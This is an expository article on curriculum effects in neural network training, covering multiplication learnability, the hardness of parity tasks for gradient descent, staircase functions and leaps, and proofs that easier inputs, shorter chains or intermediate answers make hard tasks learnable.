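# Must general reasoning be built on narrow skills? Curriculum effects in machine learning

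## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a curriculum effect occurs when training a neural network on easier tasks helps it learn a harder one. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them using examples. Curriculum effects bear on the unsettled question of whether a network can learn general reasoning directly or must first learn many narrow skills, including some that general reasoning never uses.

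The question arises because the AI systems that are best in any one domain are trained on nearly everything, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI*. The strongest models at mathematics and coding also know Roman history and cooking recipes. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it by working with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It is hard to see how training on recipes helps with number theory. Perhaps it doesn't, and companies build general models because one product can then serve every customer.

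General models tend to outperform specialised ones, but these comparisons do not settle whether general reasoning must be built on narrow skills. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 37.3% for 24 general-purpose models and 25.0% for four science-specialised ones on a test of reasoning from experimental images, but cautions that the models also differ in size and training. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that a general model scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence task, compared with 2.57 for a specialised biology model. Both models had learned from the same biological data, but the general model was much larger and its developers had rewritten the data into more fluent text.

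*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a version of the same size that had received further medical training. The medical version did worse on both tests of medical jargon. Because it had started as a general model, the result concerns the value of extra narrow training and doesn't show how a model with no general training would have done. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model with no general training, which learned only from 60,000 synthetic examples on the engineering analysis of shafts. Its developers did not compare it with a general model given the same examples, and they call the outcome an open question.

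Some domains do not require broad training. Michaud and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Where a narrow model is enough, it could be smaller and cheaper to run than a general model, and it could lack dangerous knowledge that a general model picks up.

### How a network learns

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. The parameters start at random values. The network produces outputs for a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss turns the errors in those outputs into a single number, which is high when the outputs are bad. Calculus then gives the gradient: for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss and starts again with new examples. If θ stands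 for all the parameters together, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one update is

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient. A large training run makes this update many thousands of times.

Gradient descent is like walking downhill in thick fog. The walker can feel the slope underfoot but can't see whether there is a deeper valley beyond the next ridge. Training can therefore get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the parameters where every small change increases the loss, even though a distant setting would be far better. It can also stall on a plateau, where the loss is so flat that the slope gives almost no direction.

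For a language model the first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, gradient descent adjusts the parameters so as to raise

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gave to each token in light of the tokens before it. Nothing in this formula separates reasoning from trivia. A better guess at a footballer's birthplace lowers the loss in the same way as a better guess at the next line of a proof. Developers follow pretraining with further stages that make the model useful as an assistant or better at solving problems, but these start from whatever pretraining has left in the parameters.

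### Component and composite tasks

A composite task is one that a learner solves by combining the solutions of simpler tasks, called its component tasks. Long division is an example. To divide 936 by 4, a pupil finds that 4 goes into 9 twice, multiplies 2 by 4, subtracts the 8 from the 9, brings down the 3 to make 13, and repeats these steps until no digits are left, which gives 234. The component tasks here are multiplying by a single digit and subtracting. Subtraction is also a composite task, because it has components of its own, such as borrowing.

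Multiplication allows a more exact statement. Write the digits of two numbers from right to left as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The digit c_k of the product then comes from three small calculations:

s_k = the sum of all products a_i b_j with i + j = k

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10

r_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) divided by 10, rounded down

Here r_k is the carry into the next column, and the carry into the rightmost column is zero. For 12 × 34, the rightmost column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The next gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the pupil writes 0 and carries 1. The last gives 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, so the product is 408. The component tasks are multiplying pairs of digits, adding up a column and carrying. A digit in the middle of a long product depends on many pairs of digits and on every column to its right.

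In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) gave the name "curriculum learning" to training a network on easy examples before hard ones. They traced the idea to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments on learning grammar and compared it to how trainers "shape" animals' behavior. They proposed that a good order could both speed up training and lead to a better final solution. The term now also covers training on easier tasks alongside the harder one, because a network may learn a mixture in order of difficulty even when nobody arranges it that way. Such an order is called an implicit curriculum. It offers an explanation of why breadth might help, because a large enough mixture of text will contain many of the components of a hard task along with the task itself.

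### What a network can represent and what training can find

A network can represent a skill if some setting of its parameters would let it perform the skill, and it can learn the skill if training reaches such a setting. The gap between the two can be very wide, and multiplication is an unusually clear example.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. One network trained on 80,800 examples that gave only the problem and the answer. After 13 passes through the data, it got about 1% of products entirely right, and it was no better after 60. It did get about 81% of individual digits right, because it learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the ones in the middle. A larger network with twelve layers failed in the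 same way.

The researchers then gave an identical two-layer network the same problems with each partial product and running total written out. With every pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of this working, until only the problem and the answer remained. This network reached 100%. The first network's parameters could therefore also have been set to solve the problems, but gradient descent on answers alone had not found that setting.

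Bai and colleagues examined the successful network and found that its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the sequence, where the second layer could retrieve the ones it needed. They also produced the skill without any written working by adding a second training target, which required the network to predict the running total for each column internally. Accuracy rose to 99%.

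How hard a skill is to learn also depends on how the problem is presented and which network learns it. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication looks difficult only because researchers present it as a single row of digits to a network ill-suited to it. Wei arranged two binary numbers as a grid, where each cell held the product of one digit from each number, and used a 321-parameter network that repeatedly updates each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits. Five other designs, including transformers, learned the single update perfectly on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it on longer numbers.

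This is good evidence against treating "unlearnable" as a property of a task alone. It is weaker evidence that a network can do without components, because Wei's network never had to find them. The grid supplies every digit-by-digit product in advance, each training example shows the correct next step of the method, and the repetition that joins the steps is part of the design, so what the network learned was itself a component task.

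### Three claims about preparation

People who say that general reasoning "must be built on" narrow skills may mean any of three things, which need different evidence:

- The speed claim: preparation on other tasks makes a skill quicker to learn.
- The necessity claim: without preparation, no feasible amount of data and computing would produce the skill.
- The junk claim: the preparation must include material that the finished skill does not use.

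Suppose a network masters four-digit multiplication in a day when its training data include partial products, and in a month when they do not. The speed claim, that partial products make learning faster, is then true, but the necessity claim, that the network cannot learn without them, is false because a month of training is feasible.

If the network without partial products needed more training than anyone could afford, the necessity claim would be true. Bai and colleagues' failed runs suggest this for small transformers but don't establish it, because no experiment can try every training budget. Bai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a two-billion-parameter model reached 95% on multiplication through ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the task). Even if the necessity claim always held, the junk claim could still be false, because the successful network continues to use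 partial products as a working part of the finished skill every time it multiplies.

The junk claim is true of multiplication only if a network must first learn something it later stops using. For example, it might have to start by guessing the leading digit from the rounded sizes of the two numbers, a rule of thumb it no longer needs once it can calculate exactly, column by column. Networks in these experiments, including one that went on to succeed, did learn the outermost digits first, but that order alone does not show that learning the middle digits depended on any such rule.

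The junk claim is the strongest of the three and implies the other two. Many curriculum experiments establish only the speed claim, which doesn't show whether the junk claim is true.

### Two meanings of junk

Junk learning is the learning of narrow skills, rules of thumb or facts that the finished ability does not use. The term covers both discarded steps, which helped the network acquire that ability, and waste, which did not.

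The written working in Bai and colleagues' experiment was a discarded step. The network learned to write out partial products in a fixed format, benefited from doing so, and eventually stopped writing them. But the step was replaceable, since another method reached 99% without written working. Both successful methods guided the network towards the intermediate results. Stock-ticker symbols in a pretraining collection are a more likely example of waste, at least for a model meant to prove theorems.

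The junk claim can be true only if some of the junk is a discarded step, material that helped the model learn a skill but is no longer needed for it. In a finished model, which may hold many facts and habits irrelevant to the task, discarded steps look the same as material that never helped. To tell them apart, a researcher has to leave the material out, train again and see whether the skill still appears. Removing the material from the finished model only tests whether the skill still depends on it. The skill may have needed the material during training, just as an arch that stands on its own may have needed a frame while it was being built.

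Memorised answers are hard to classify, because they may be a stage on the way to a general method or merely what a network finds first. In an effect known as grokking, a small network first memorises the answers to its arithmetic exercises but fails on new ones, and much later switches to a general method. Gwern's speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* treats too much memorisation as an obstacle to abstraction, because it settles a network into the wrong method, but also asks why such networks seem to need to "memorize to generalize".

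### The main positions

Michaud and colleagues argue that breadth is sometimes necessary, because their small networks learned a composite task far more readily when the training data included its components. They doubt, though, how closely such an artificial task resembles real ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, attributed the size of current models to dirty data. He said that most of a big model's capacity goes into memorising an internet full of "garbage", and that a far smaller "cognitive core" could keep the ability to think without that memorised material. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) go further in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*. They argue that pretraining on ordinary text may trap a model in poor reasoning habits, so developers should teach reasoning from the start by rewarding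 success. Their plan still begins with a curriculum of simple synthetic tasks, so they accept that models need preparation but dispute that it must come from broad text.

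## Why gradient descent fails on some tasks without easier ones

Mathematicians have come close to proving the necessity claim for one family of problems, called parity tasks. In a parity task, a partly correct answer gets no credit, so the gradient contains almost no information about which answer is right. Adding easier terms to the target can provide this information.

### The parity task

In a parity task, each input is a string of random bits, and the label records whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The learner sees only the inputs and labels. In the examples below, the string has six bits and the hidden subset is bits 1, 3 and 4.

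| Input | Bits 1, 3 and 4 | Number of ones | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101100 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | odd |
| 001100 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | even |
| 110101 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | even |
| 011011 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | odd |
| 010010 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | even |

The first two inputs differ only in bit 1, yet they have opposite labels. *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to a light bulb connected to only some of a row of switches. Flipping any connected switch turns the bulb on or off, whatever the positions of the others.

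Other methods solve the task easily. Let s₁ be 1 if bit 1 belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not, and so on for the other bits. The first example implies that s₁ + s₃ + s₄ is odd, and the second implies that s₃ + s₄ is even. So s₁ must be 1, and bit 1 belongs to the subset. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the rest in the same way. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that the number of examples this method needs grows only in proportion to the number of bits. A small network can also represent any parity, because one hidden layer is enough if it has one more unit than the subset has bits. The difficulty is finding the right parameters by gradient descent.

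### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

The argument is easier to follow if +1 stands for a zero and −1 for a one. The parity of a subset S is then just the product of its bits,

χ_S(x) = the product of x_i over all i in S,

which is +1 when the number of ones is even and −1 when it is odd.

Different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs. The correlation of the parities on subsets S and T is the average of χ_S(x) χ_T(x) over all inputs. Any bit in both subsets appears twice in this product and cancels, because its square is 1. This leaves the product of the bits that belong to only one of the subsets. Each of those is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others, so the average is zero unless S and T are the same. Suppose the hidden subset is bits 1, 3 and 4 and a learner guesses bits 1, 3 and 5. The product reduces to x₄x₅, which averages zero. The guess has two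 of the three bits right but gives the correct label exactly half the time, which is no better than chance.

The second step takes N candidate parities and any fixed function g whose average square is at most 1. Because the candidates are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes, and the correlations of g with them behave like the coordinates of an arrow no longer than 1. By Pythagoras's theorem the squares of those coordinates add up to at most 1. Averaged over the N candidates, therefore,

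average of (correlation of g with χ_S)² ≤ 1/N.

A function can correlate strongly with a few of the candidates but not with most of them.

The third step connects this to training. Let f be the network's output, let the loss be half the average squared error, and let g_j be the rate at which f changes with parameter θ_j. The gradient for that parameter is

∂L/∂θ_j = average of f(x) g_j(x) − average of χ_S(x) g_j(x).

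The first average is the same for every target, so only the second depends on the hidden subset. The second average is the correlation of a parity with a fixed function, which the second step showed to be tiny for most parities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) combine these steps into a theorem in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. At any setting of the parameters, the variance of the gradient across N equally likely parities is at most G²/N, where G² is a bound on the average squared length of the vector of all the g_j. The theorem holds for every architecture, however deep or wide the network is.

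There are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 bits out of 64. The average squared correlation is then at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a typical correlation is no larger than 0.00000005. There are only 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits, so the typical correlation can be as large as 0.0013. To detect a correlation of size c among random variation, a learner needs roughly 1/c² examples, which is hundreds of thousands for 4 bits and hundreds of trillions for 16 bits.

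A network has many parameters and takes many steps, so it has many chances to pick up a signal. The statistical query model, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, takes account of this. A learner in this model never sees single examples. It asks for averages over the data and receives answers that contain small errors, much as gradient descent uses an average over a batch. Edelman and colleagues give a version for neural networks with r parameters, T training steps and an error of up to τ in each entry of the gradient. Suppose that

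rT / (τ²δ) ≤ half the number of candidate subsets.

Then, for at least one of the candidate parities, the parameters after T steps do not depend on the target, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters, and τ and δ are both 0.01. For parities of 16 bits out of 64, the inequality holds for about 24,000 steps, so for at least one such parity the network has at least a 99% chance of having learned nothing after that many steps. For parities of 4 bits out of 64, the inequality fails at the first step, so the bound does not rule out learning.

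### How much the proofs cover

The statistical query bound doesn't strictly apply to ordinary training, because it lets an adversary choose the errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a limit on learners who receive only noisy averages applies to a real training algorithm only if someone also proves that the algorithm could have run on such averages. This gap matters because Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, showed that a network can learn parities efficiently from small batches if its designers choose the starting parameters carefully. Shoshani and Shamir describe such networks as, in effect, running Gaussian elimination. It is therefore impossible to prove that every network fails on parity, and the useful proofs concern standard networks with ordinary random starting values.

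A second weakness of the classic bound is that it only guarantees that some parity is hard for each algorithm. Shoshani and Shamir proved that every parity above a certain size is hard for networks with one hidden layer that start from random values and receive a little random noise at each step. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits. Their result also covers the parity of all the input bits, where there is no hidden subset to search for, so finding the relevant bits is not the only difficulty.

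Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, removed the artificial noise and analysed plain stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. They proved that, in any number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs, two-layer networks trained this way cannot learn periodic functions, which extend parity from bits to continuous inputs. The signal in each gradient is so weak compared with the variation between examples that the parameters drift almost at random. In many dimensions, random drift rarely lines up with the few directions that matter. With 10,000 inputs and one relevant direction, the typical alignment would be about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

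### What networks do in practice

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on randomly chosen parities, which on average involve half the input bits. With around 30 input bits, the networks did no better than chance after any reasonable amount of training.

Gradient descent can succeed when the relevant subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. For every kind of network and every task, at least one learning rate led to a solution within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The error typically stayed close to chance for most of the run and then fell suddenly.

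Evidence from Barak and colleagues suggests that training is not a blind search that eventually succeeds by chance, although a curve like that resembles one. A blind search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million trials did. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting parameters and very little on which random examples it was trained on.

Their explanation is that the network makes steady progress that doesn't show in the loss. At the start of training, the gradient for a unit's weight on a relevant bit depends on how strongly the unit's on-off pattern correlates with the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. For an irrelevant bit, it depends on the correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits. In the cases they could analyse, the first correlation is slightly larger, so the weights on relevant bits grow a little faster than the rest. Ignoring constant factors,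 the difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2) for strings of n bits, or 0.002 for 4 relevant bits out of 64, and estimating it reliably takes around n^(k−1) examples. The error stays near chance until the weights on relevant bits are much larger than the others. When the researchers measured how far each weight had moved from its starting value, they found gradual growth throughout the plateau.

In about 200,000 training runs, Edelman and colleagues found that a wider network can make up for a smaller dataset, because it is more likely to contain a unit that starts close to the right subset. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reports that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry reaches the statistical query bound.

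These networks learned small parities without an easier task, so small parities support at most the claim that easier tasks speed up learning. Easier tasks may become necessary as the number of relevant bits grows, because each additional bit multiplies the training required by roughly the length of the string. A network can learn a parity of a few bits if it trains long enough, but with 16 relevant bits out of 64, an ordinary network would need an infeasible amount of training.

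### Staircase functions and leaps

Adding easier terms to a target can remove the plateau. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets that depend on the same three bits, again written as +1 or −1:

A: y = x₁x₂x₃

B: y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Target A is the parity of three bits. Fixing any one or two of them leaves the average label at zero, so the learner has to find all three together.

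The learner can find the bits in target B one at a time. The label averages 1 over all inputs with x₁ = +1 and −1 over those with x₁ = −1, so the learner can easily detect the first bit. Among inputs with x₁ = +1, the label is 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which averages 2 when x₂ = +1 and 0 when x₂ = −1, so the second bit is now easy to detect too. When both bits are fixed at +1, the label is 2 + x₃, and the third bit is just as easy to find. Functions built up like this are called staircase functions.

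The "leap" of a target is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. Target A has a single term with three variables, so its leap is 3. Target B adds one variable at a time, so its leap is 1. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ has a leap of 4, because learning x₁ still leaves four variables to find together.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that a target's leap determines how many training steps it takes to learn, with one fresh example per step. If a target has leap L and depends on a fixed number of its n inputs, they expect the number of steps to grow as n^(L−1), or as n if L is 1. The table shows the formula's values for 100 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

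| Target | Leap | Growth in steps | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | 10 billion |

The last two rows differ by a single intermediate term, which cuts the cost by a factor of a million.

Part of this is proved. The 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues shows that very wide two-layer networks, in the training regime it studies, can learn target B but not target A from a number of examples proportional to n. More generally, a leap of 1 is necessary for learning at that rate, and it is also sufficient apart from rare coincidences in the coefficients. For larger leaps, the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues proves the formula only for a class of nested functions with Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, and only for a modified form of training that adjusts one layer at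 a time and keeps the weights within limits. The same paper proves that any learner restricted to noisy correlations with the label needs resources that grow exponentially with the leap. The formula remains a conjecture for ordinary training of all layers together on general targets, although *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) cites several later results on parities that support it.

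The effect also occurs in decision trees. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs* finds that trees grown by choosing the best single split at each point need exponentially many examples whenever the leap is greater than 1. Neural networks perform rather better than these trees when steps are missing.

The staircase appears in experiments with ordinary training. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs on a target with four nested terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of variables. This curriculum was implicit, because the network received the whole target from the first step and only the difficulty of the terms determined the order.

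The easier terms help by revealing which inputs matter, so they need not be steps in computing the hardest term. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ also has a leap of 1, although computing the product of three bits doesn't require their sum. If someone wanted only the product in the end, the sum would be a discarded step in the sense of the junk claim. It would also be replaceable, since adding x₁ + x₁x₂ to the product instead gives target B, which also has a leap of 1. But finding the relevant inputs is not always enough. Abbe and colleagues describe targets in which a simple sum reveals every relevant variable, but a large parity of those variables may still be too hard to compute. This agrees with Shoshani and Shamir's result for the parity of all the bits.

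A composite task usually builds on a few earlier results rather than on everything learned so far. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) brings the theory closer to this with "hierarchical staircase functions", in which each new term builds on a limited number of earlier ones.

### Do natural reasoning tasks resemble parity?

The hardness argument assumes that the input bits are random and independent, and that a partly correct answer earns no credit. Real data rarely meet the first condition. Suppose each bit is zero three-quarters of the time. If zero is coded as +1 and one as −1, the average bit is 0.5 instead of 0. For a parity of three bits, the average of the label times a relevant bit is then 0.5² = 0.25, while for an irrelevant bit it is 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. This difference makes the relevant bits easy to identify, so no easier task is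 needed. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently when the inputs have some helpful structure. However, the structure helps less as the number of relevant bits grows. With 16 relevant bits, the gap between the two averages in this example falls to about 0.00002.

The problem also occurs with continuous inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote a theorem on periodic functions that covers a wide range of smooth input distributions, including many Gaussian ones.

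The second condition is harder to judge. A long calculation can closely resemble parity when the learner sees only the final answer. Nine correct steps and one wrong one usually give a wrong answer, and nothing in that answer shows that the learner was close. Some programming tasks are similar, since one wrong character can make a program fail every test. Barak and colleagues leave open how far language and programming tasks contain searches of this kind. Edelman and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence that the resemblance extends beyond toy problems. They tested two changes that had helped with parity, wider networks and sparser starting weights, on 16 real tabular classification datasets. Wider networks almost always did better, and sparser starting weights helped on some datasets. But those tasks involve picking out a few useful columns from many, which is fairly different from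 reasoning.

Ordinary text, however, seldom presents a hard task alone. It includes short sums as well as long ones, and many solutions include their working. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) is one of several works proving that such intermediate steps can make parity learnable. A language model that has learned linear algebra from textbooks might also solve a parity puzzle by writing out the equations, without any training on parity examples. The theorems don't rule this out, because they only limit what gradient descent can learn from inputs and labels.

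This second case seems stronger for a model trained on large and varied text data. But it relies on curriculum effects, so it does not count against them. If natural tasks avoid the parity trap because the data also contain easier versions and worked steps, then a developer who filtered out that material could bring the problem back for some of those tasks.

Partial credit must also make the rest of the task easier to learn. The network that Bai and colleagues trained on multiplication answers alone earned plenty of credit for the outermost digits, but that did not make the middle ones learnable. The pattern is similar to that of x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, where an easy first term still leaves a large leap to the next, although multiplication is not a parity task and the leap formula does not strictly apply to it.

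## Proofs that easier tasks can make a hard task learnable

A task that gradient descent cannot learn from examples of that task alone may become learnable if the training data also contain easier inputs, shorter versions of the task, or the answers to its intermediate steps. Researchers have proved this for each of the three additions. Each provides a learning signal where the original task provides almost none.

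### Easier inputs

Ordinary training is very unlikely to find a parity of 20 bits hidden among 100 when zeros and ones are equally likely. Skewing the bits makes the relevant ones easier to identify. If 39 bits in every 40 are zeros, and zeros are coded as 1 and ones as −1, the average bit is 0.95. The label is the product of the 20 relevant bits, so the label times a relevant bit averages 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38, compared with 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34 for an irrelevant bit. A learner can detect that difference with roughly a thousand examples.

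Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, found that a network trained only on these sparse strings could fit them perfectly and still make many errors on balanced strings. A sparse string of 100 bits usually has two or three ones, so the network almost never sees a string with fifty. They therefore trained the network in two stages, first on sparse strings and then on balanced strings. The network learns which bits matter in the first stage and how to combine them in the second.

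They proved that a two-layer network trained this way can learn a parity of k bits out of n with computation that grows roughly as n³k⁸ in the better of their two versions. Without a curriculum, the known lower bound for gradient methods of limited precision has k in the exponent of n. The proof trains one layer at a time from convenient starting values, but experiments with more ordinary training agreed with it. A network with 100 hidden units learned the parity of 20 bits out of 100 in 16,000 epochs of two-stage training. Its error on balanced strings stayed at one half during the sparse stage, then fell quickly to zero in the second stage. The same network had learned nothing after 25,000 epochs on balanced strings alone.

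In this comparison, only one of the two networks received sparse strings, so the benefit might come from the strings and not from their order. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) isolates the effect of order by drawing both networks' examples from the same mixture, mostly balanced strings with a small share of sparse ones. One network took its examples in random order, while the other started with the sparse strings. The few sparse strings in a random batch contribute almost nothing to the average gradient. If sparse strings are rare enough, the network that starts with them learns a parity of fixed size in about n steps, while the other needs at least about n². They must be extremely rare, about one in a billion for strings of 100 bits. The lower bound also assumes some noise in the gradients.

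This theorem supports only the speed claim, since n² steps may well be feasible. Experiments by Abbe and colleagues showed a benefit under much milder conditions. With five relevant bits out of 100, the order saved the most data when 1% of the strings were sparse. With that share, the ordered network learned parities of 5, 7 and 10 bits from 100,000 examples each. The order made little difference when sparse strings were common, and it slowed learning when they made up half the data. For targets with several terms, it mostly helped the network learn the term with the fewest variables. It helped very little with ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, where the first term is already easy to find.

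Skewed strings help only if they follow the same rule as the balanced ones. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed targets, called Hamming mixtures, that don't meet this condition. The label is the parity of one set of bits, S, when the share of zeros in the string is below some threshold, and the parity of a separate set, T, when it is above. Suppose the threshold is 40% and the first stage uses long strings with about 25% zeros. The label is the parity of S for nearly all of those strings and the parity of T for nearly all balanced strings, so the first stage gives the network almost no information about which bits are in T. Adding a stage with 45% zeros does not solve the problem in general, because another mixture could have its threshold at 47%.

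The theorem shows that for every curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a Hamming mixture that no fully connected network of reasonable size can learn in a polynomial number of noisy gradient steps, provided that T grows with the length of the string. Cornacchia and Mossel conjecture that a curriculum would succeed if it shifted the share of zeros gradually, without distinct stages.

### Shorter versions of the task

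Parity is an unusual model of reasoning because a shallow network can represent it. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a task that seems to need more layers as the chain of reasoning grows. The task resembles answering a question by combining a text with outside knowledge. For example, someone who reads that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday must also know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays.

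In the k-fold composition task, the learner follows a chain through 2k lookup tables. The learner has to work out half of the tables, which are hidden and stay the same in every example. The other half are visible in the input and change from one example to the next. Each table is a permutation of N items, so it never sends two items to the same item. The following chain has k = 2 and starts at item 1.

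| Table | Visible in the input? | Move |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden table | No | 1 → 2 |
| First visible table | Yes | 2 → 1 |
| Second hidden table | No | 1 → 3 |
| Second visible table | Yes | 3 → 2 |

The label is only the final item, 2. A learner that knows the first hidden table but not the second will be right about one time in N, which is no better than chance, so finding the first table doesn't improve its accuracy.

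A transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can represent the task, and about kN log N examples contain enough information to determine every hidden table. Wang and colleagues nevertheless proved that if a statistical query learner (one that receives only noisy averages over the data) trains on k-fold examples alone, either its running time or its number of examples must grow exponentially with k. Like the classic bound for parity, this one does not show that any particular target is hard. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes this limitation in most hardness results about composition.

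The researchers then added shorter chains. Their curriculum starts with one-step chains, each using one hidden and one visible table, and doubles the length at every stage until it reaches k. The short chains start at every point along the long one, so together they cover all the hidden tables.

In a one-step example, the hidden table always points to the answer's entry in one visible table, while the answer's position in the other visible tables is random. Averaged over many examples, the gradient therefore directs the first layer's attention, which a transformer uses to pick out tokens, to the right entry. After this stage, the first layer can supply the result of one step from any starting point.

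The second layer then only has to learn to join two of these results, by looking up where the next step leads from the item where the first step ends. The third layer joins two two-step results in the same way, so a chain of 16 steps takes five stages. The theorem guarantees success with a number of examples per stage that grows roughly as k⁴N⁶, which is large but not exponential in k.

A second theorem shows that the network learns these lengths in the same order without staged training, provided the data contain all of them in equal amounts from the start. The cause of this implicit curriculum is known exactly. An untrained first layer outputs a plain average that carries no information, so the gradients for the layers above it are close to zero. At first, only the first layer can learn, and it learns from the one-step chains. Once it has learned them, the second layer starts to receive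 a signal, and then the third.

Both theorems assume a heavily simplified form of training. Each layer learns in a single large step, each chain length has its own output, and the researchers fix in advance the weights that copy information from one layer to the next. These weights contain no information about the hidden tables, but they do carry partial results through the network. When Wang and colleagues analysed how the network might learn these weights too, they found that the gradient vanished if the weights started at zero.

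They also ran an experiment with a standard transformer and a standard training method. One network trained on 100,000 examples divided evenly among chains of one, two and four steps, and learned the four-step task. Another trained only on four-step chains and failed. A single failure at one length doesn't rule out that more training would have helped. But the failure is consistent with the lower bound, and it occurred on a very short chain.

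*Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports a similar result for parities, in which a single mixture of all the curriculum's stages could replace the curriculum. This is consistent with the finding by Abbe and colleagues that order matters, because their data contained much less easy material. An even mixture gives every level of difficulty a substantial share of each batch, but when only one string in a thousand is sparse, the sparse strings have almost no influence unless the network trains on them separately. For a developer, including enough easy material may therefore matter more than deciding when to present it.

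### Intermediate answers

The data can also include the answers to the intermediate steps of each hard problem. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, did this for a parity of half the input bits. They paired up the relevant bits and gave the parity of each pair, then did the same with the results until one answer remained. For example, if the input is 10010010 and the relevant bits are the 1st, 3rd, 4th and 7th, the first pair contains one 1, which is odd, and the second contains two, which is even. With 1 for odd and 0 for even, the network trains on the input followed by 1, 0 and the final answer, 1.

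Each answer now depends on only two earlier tokens, and gradient descent can learn parities that small. With 32 input bits, there are 496 pairs of bits but about 601 million sets of 16.

At test time the network has to rely on its own intermediate answers, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. With 16 relevant bits, the network gives 15 answers, including the final one. If each is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

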